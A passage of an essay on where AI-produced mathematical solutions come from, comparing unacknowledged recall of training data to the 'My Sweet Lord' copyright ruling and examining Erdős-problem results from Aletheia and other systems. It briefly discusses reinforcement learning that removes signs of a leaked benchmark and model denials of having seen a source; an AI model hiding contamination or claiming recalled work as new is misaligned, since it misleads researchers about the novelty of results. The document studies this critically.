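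Judge Pierce (1983) affirmed the ruling in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*. Harrison's side argued that liability for unconscious copying would make copyright too much like patent law. Pierce replied that someone who copies a song and forgets its source has still copied it, so the rule doesn't conflict with the freedom to create the same thing independently. He also worried that a defense of innocent intent could be hard to disprove. But he distinguished an earlier case in which the shared themes were trite, the older song was obscure, and the court believed the defendant's denial of having heard it. That court had said that simple themes are "likely to recur spontaneously".

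A model's failure to recite a source doesn't show that it derived its answer independently, and neither would a sincere-sounding denial. Failed recall isn't evidence of copying either. When Judge Owen found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine", he relied on an unusual match between the songs and on the fact that Harrison had certainly heard the earlier one. A match on `age >= 18` is evidence only of exposure, because the expression is too common for the match to be unusual.

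Reinforcement learning that removes the signs of a leaked benchmark doesn't change where the model's knowledge came from. Similarly, when George Harrison later recorded "My Sweet Lord" himself, he left out the grace note. Judge Owen found this interesting but legally irrelevant, because the song still had the same origin.

### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

Mathematicians encountered unacknowledged recall when AI systems began to answer questions posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand of these problems, and "open" there means roughly that someone has looked for a published solution without finding one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes literature searches that found published solutions to ten problems the site had not marked as solved, so those proofs clearly came from existing publications.

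The origins of solutions were harder to establish in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which describes running Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025. Human graders judged 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For five of the 13, Aletheia had identified a solution in the literature. For three more, it produced a solution that people later found in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, down from nine before the researchers and outside experts found earlier work.

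Erdős-1089 is the problem of how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians answered it in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia's reasoning log doesn't show it opening their paper, but contains many mentions of the paper's sequel. Under the project's rules, the AI's solution counted as independent rediscovery, yet Feng and colleagues call it a "very likely" case of subconscious plagiarism by AI.

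Erdős-397 concerns central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose half of an even number of objects. It asks whether only finitely many pairs of different products of these numbers are equal. Aletheia found an endless family of solutions:

{k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1}

For k = 3, the product of the coefficients for 3, 4 and 50 equals the product for 2, 6 and 49. GPT-5.2 Pro and another system, Aristotle, later found the same counterexample. People then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two systems may have recalled the same published solution, or this family may be the natural one to find. Nobody has measured how often solvers who haven't seen the test question find it.

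Feng and colleagues searched the reasoning logs to check that Aletheia had not taken the three rediscovered solutions directly from published ones, but acknowledged that they could not detect leakage from its training data. They claimed no novelty for the eight solutions already in the literature, and called their count of new results an upper bound. They also pointed out that a formal proof checker cannot show where a proof came from, because it tests only whether the proof is correct.

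*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) similarly dates its claim, calling this the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing". A contributor known for locating such solutions had searched without success. But Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain the result and is also one of Feng's coauthors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The failure to find a published solution is good evidence that the AI did not recite a complete answer, though it may have recalled much of the method. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, accordingly examines each result's origin separately from its correctness.

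### What would settle the question

Researchers could settle some of these cases with a model whose training data was fully searchable. If the data contained neither the 1981 remark nor any equivalent of it, and the model had no outside source during the attempt, its answer to Erdős-1089 could not have been a memory of that remark. Searching for exact text would not be enough, because the same result can be stated in different notation. The search would also have to cover post-training data and any training material the model wrote itself. Even a thorough search might miss a solution spread over many fragments, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with scrambled text.

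If the search did find the solution, researchers would still need to know whether the model had used it. They could train a copy without the solution and put both copies through the same post-training, because of the resurfacing that Kocyigit and Yildirim found. If the clean copy solves the problem just as often, the model can solve it without having seen the solution, but this doesn't show how the exposed copy got its answer.

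Researchers could narrow this down by comparing the two copies' variety, length and reasoning on problems that both solve, which would remove the main flaw in *Cross-Context Verification*. They could also check when each copy settles on its answer. If the exposed copy settles before writing anything and the clean copy settles only after many steps, the exposed copy is probably recalling the answer. But Cox and colleagues' technique was built for questions with two possible answers, and would need considerable work before it could work on proofs or patches.

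Only the developer could run these checks on most commercial models, and retraining a large model with one solution removed from its training data would usually cost far more than the result is worth.
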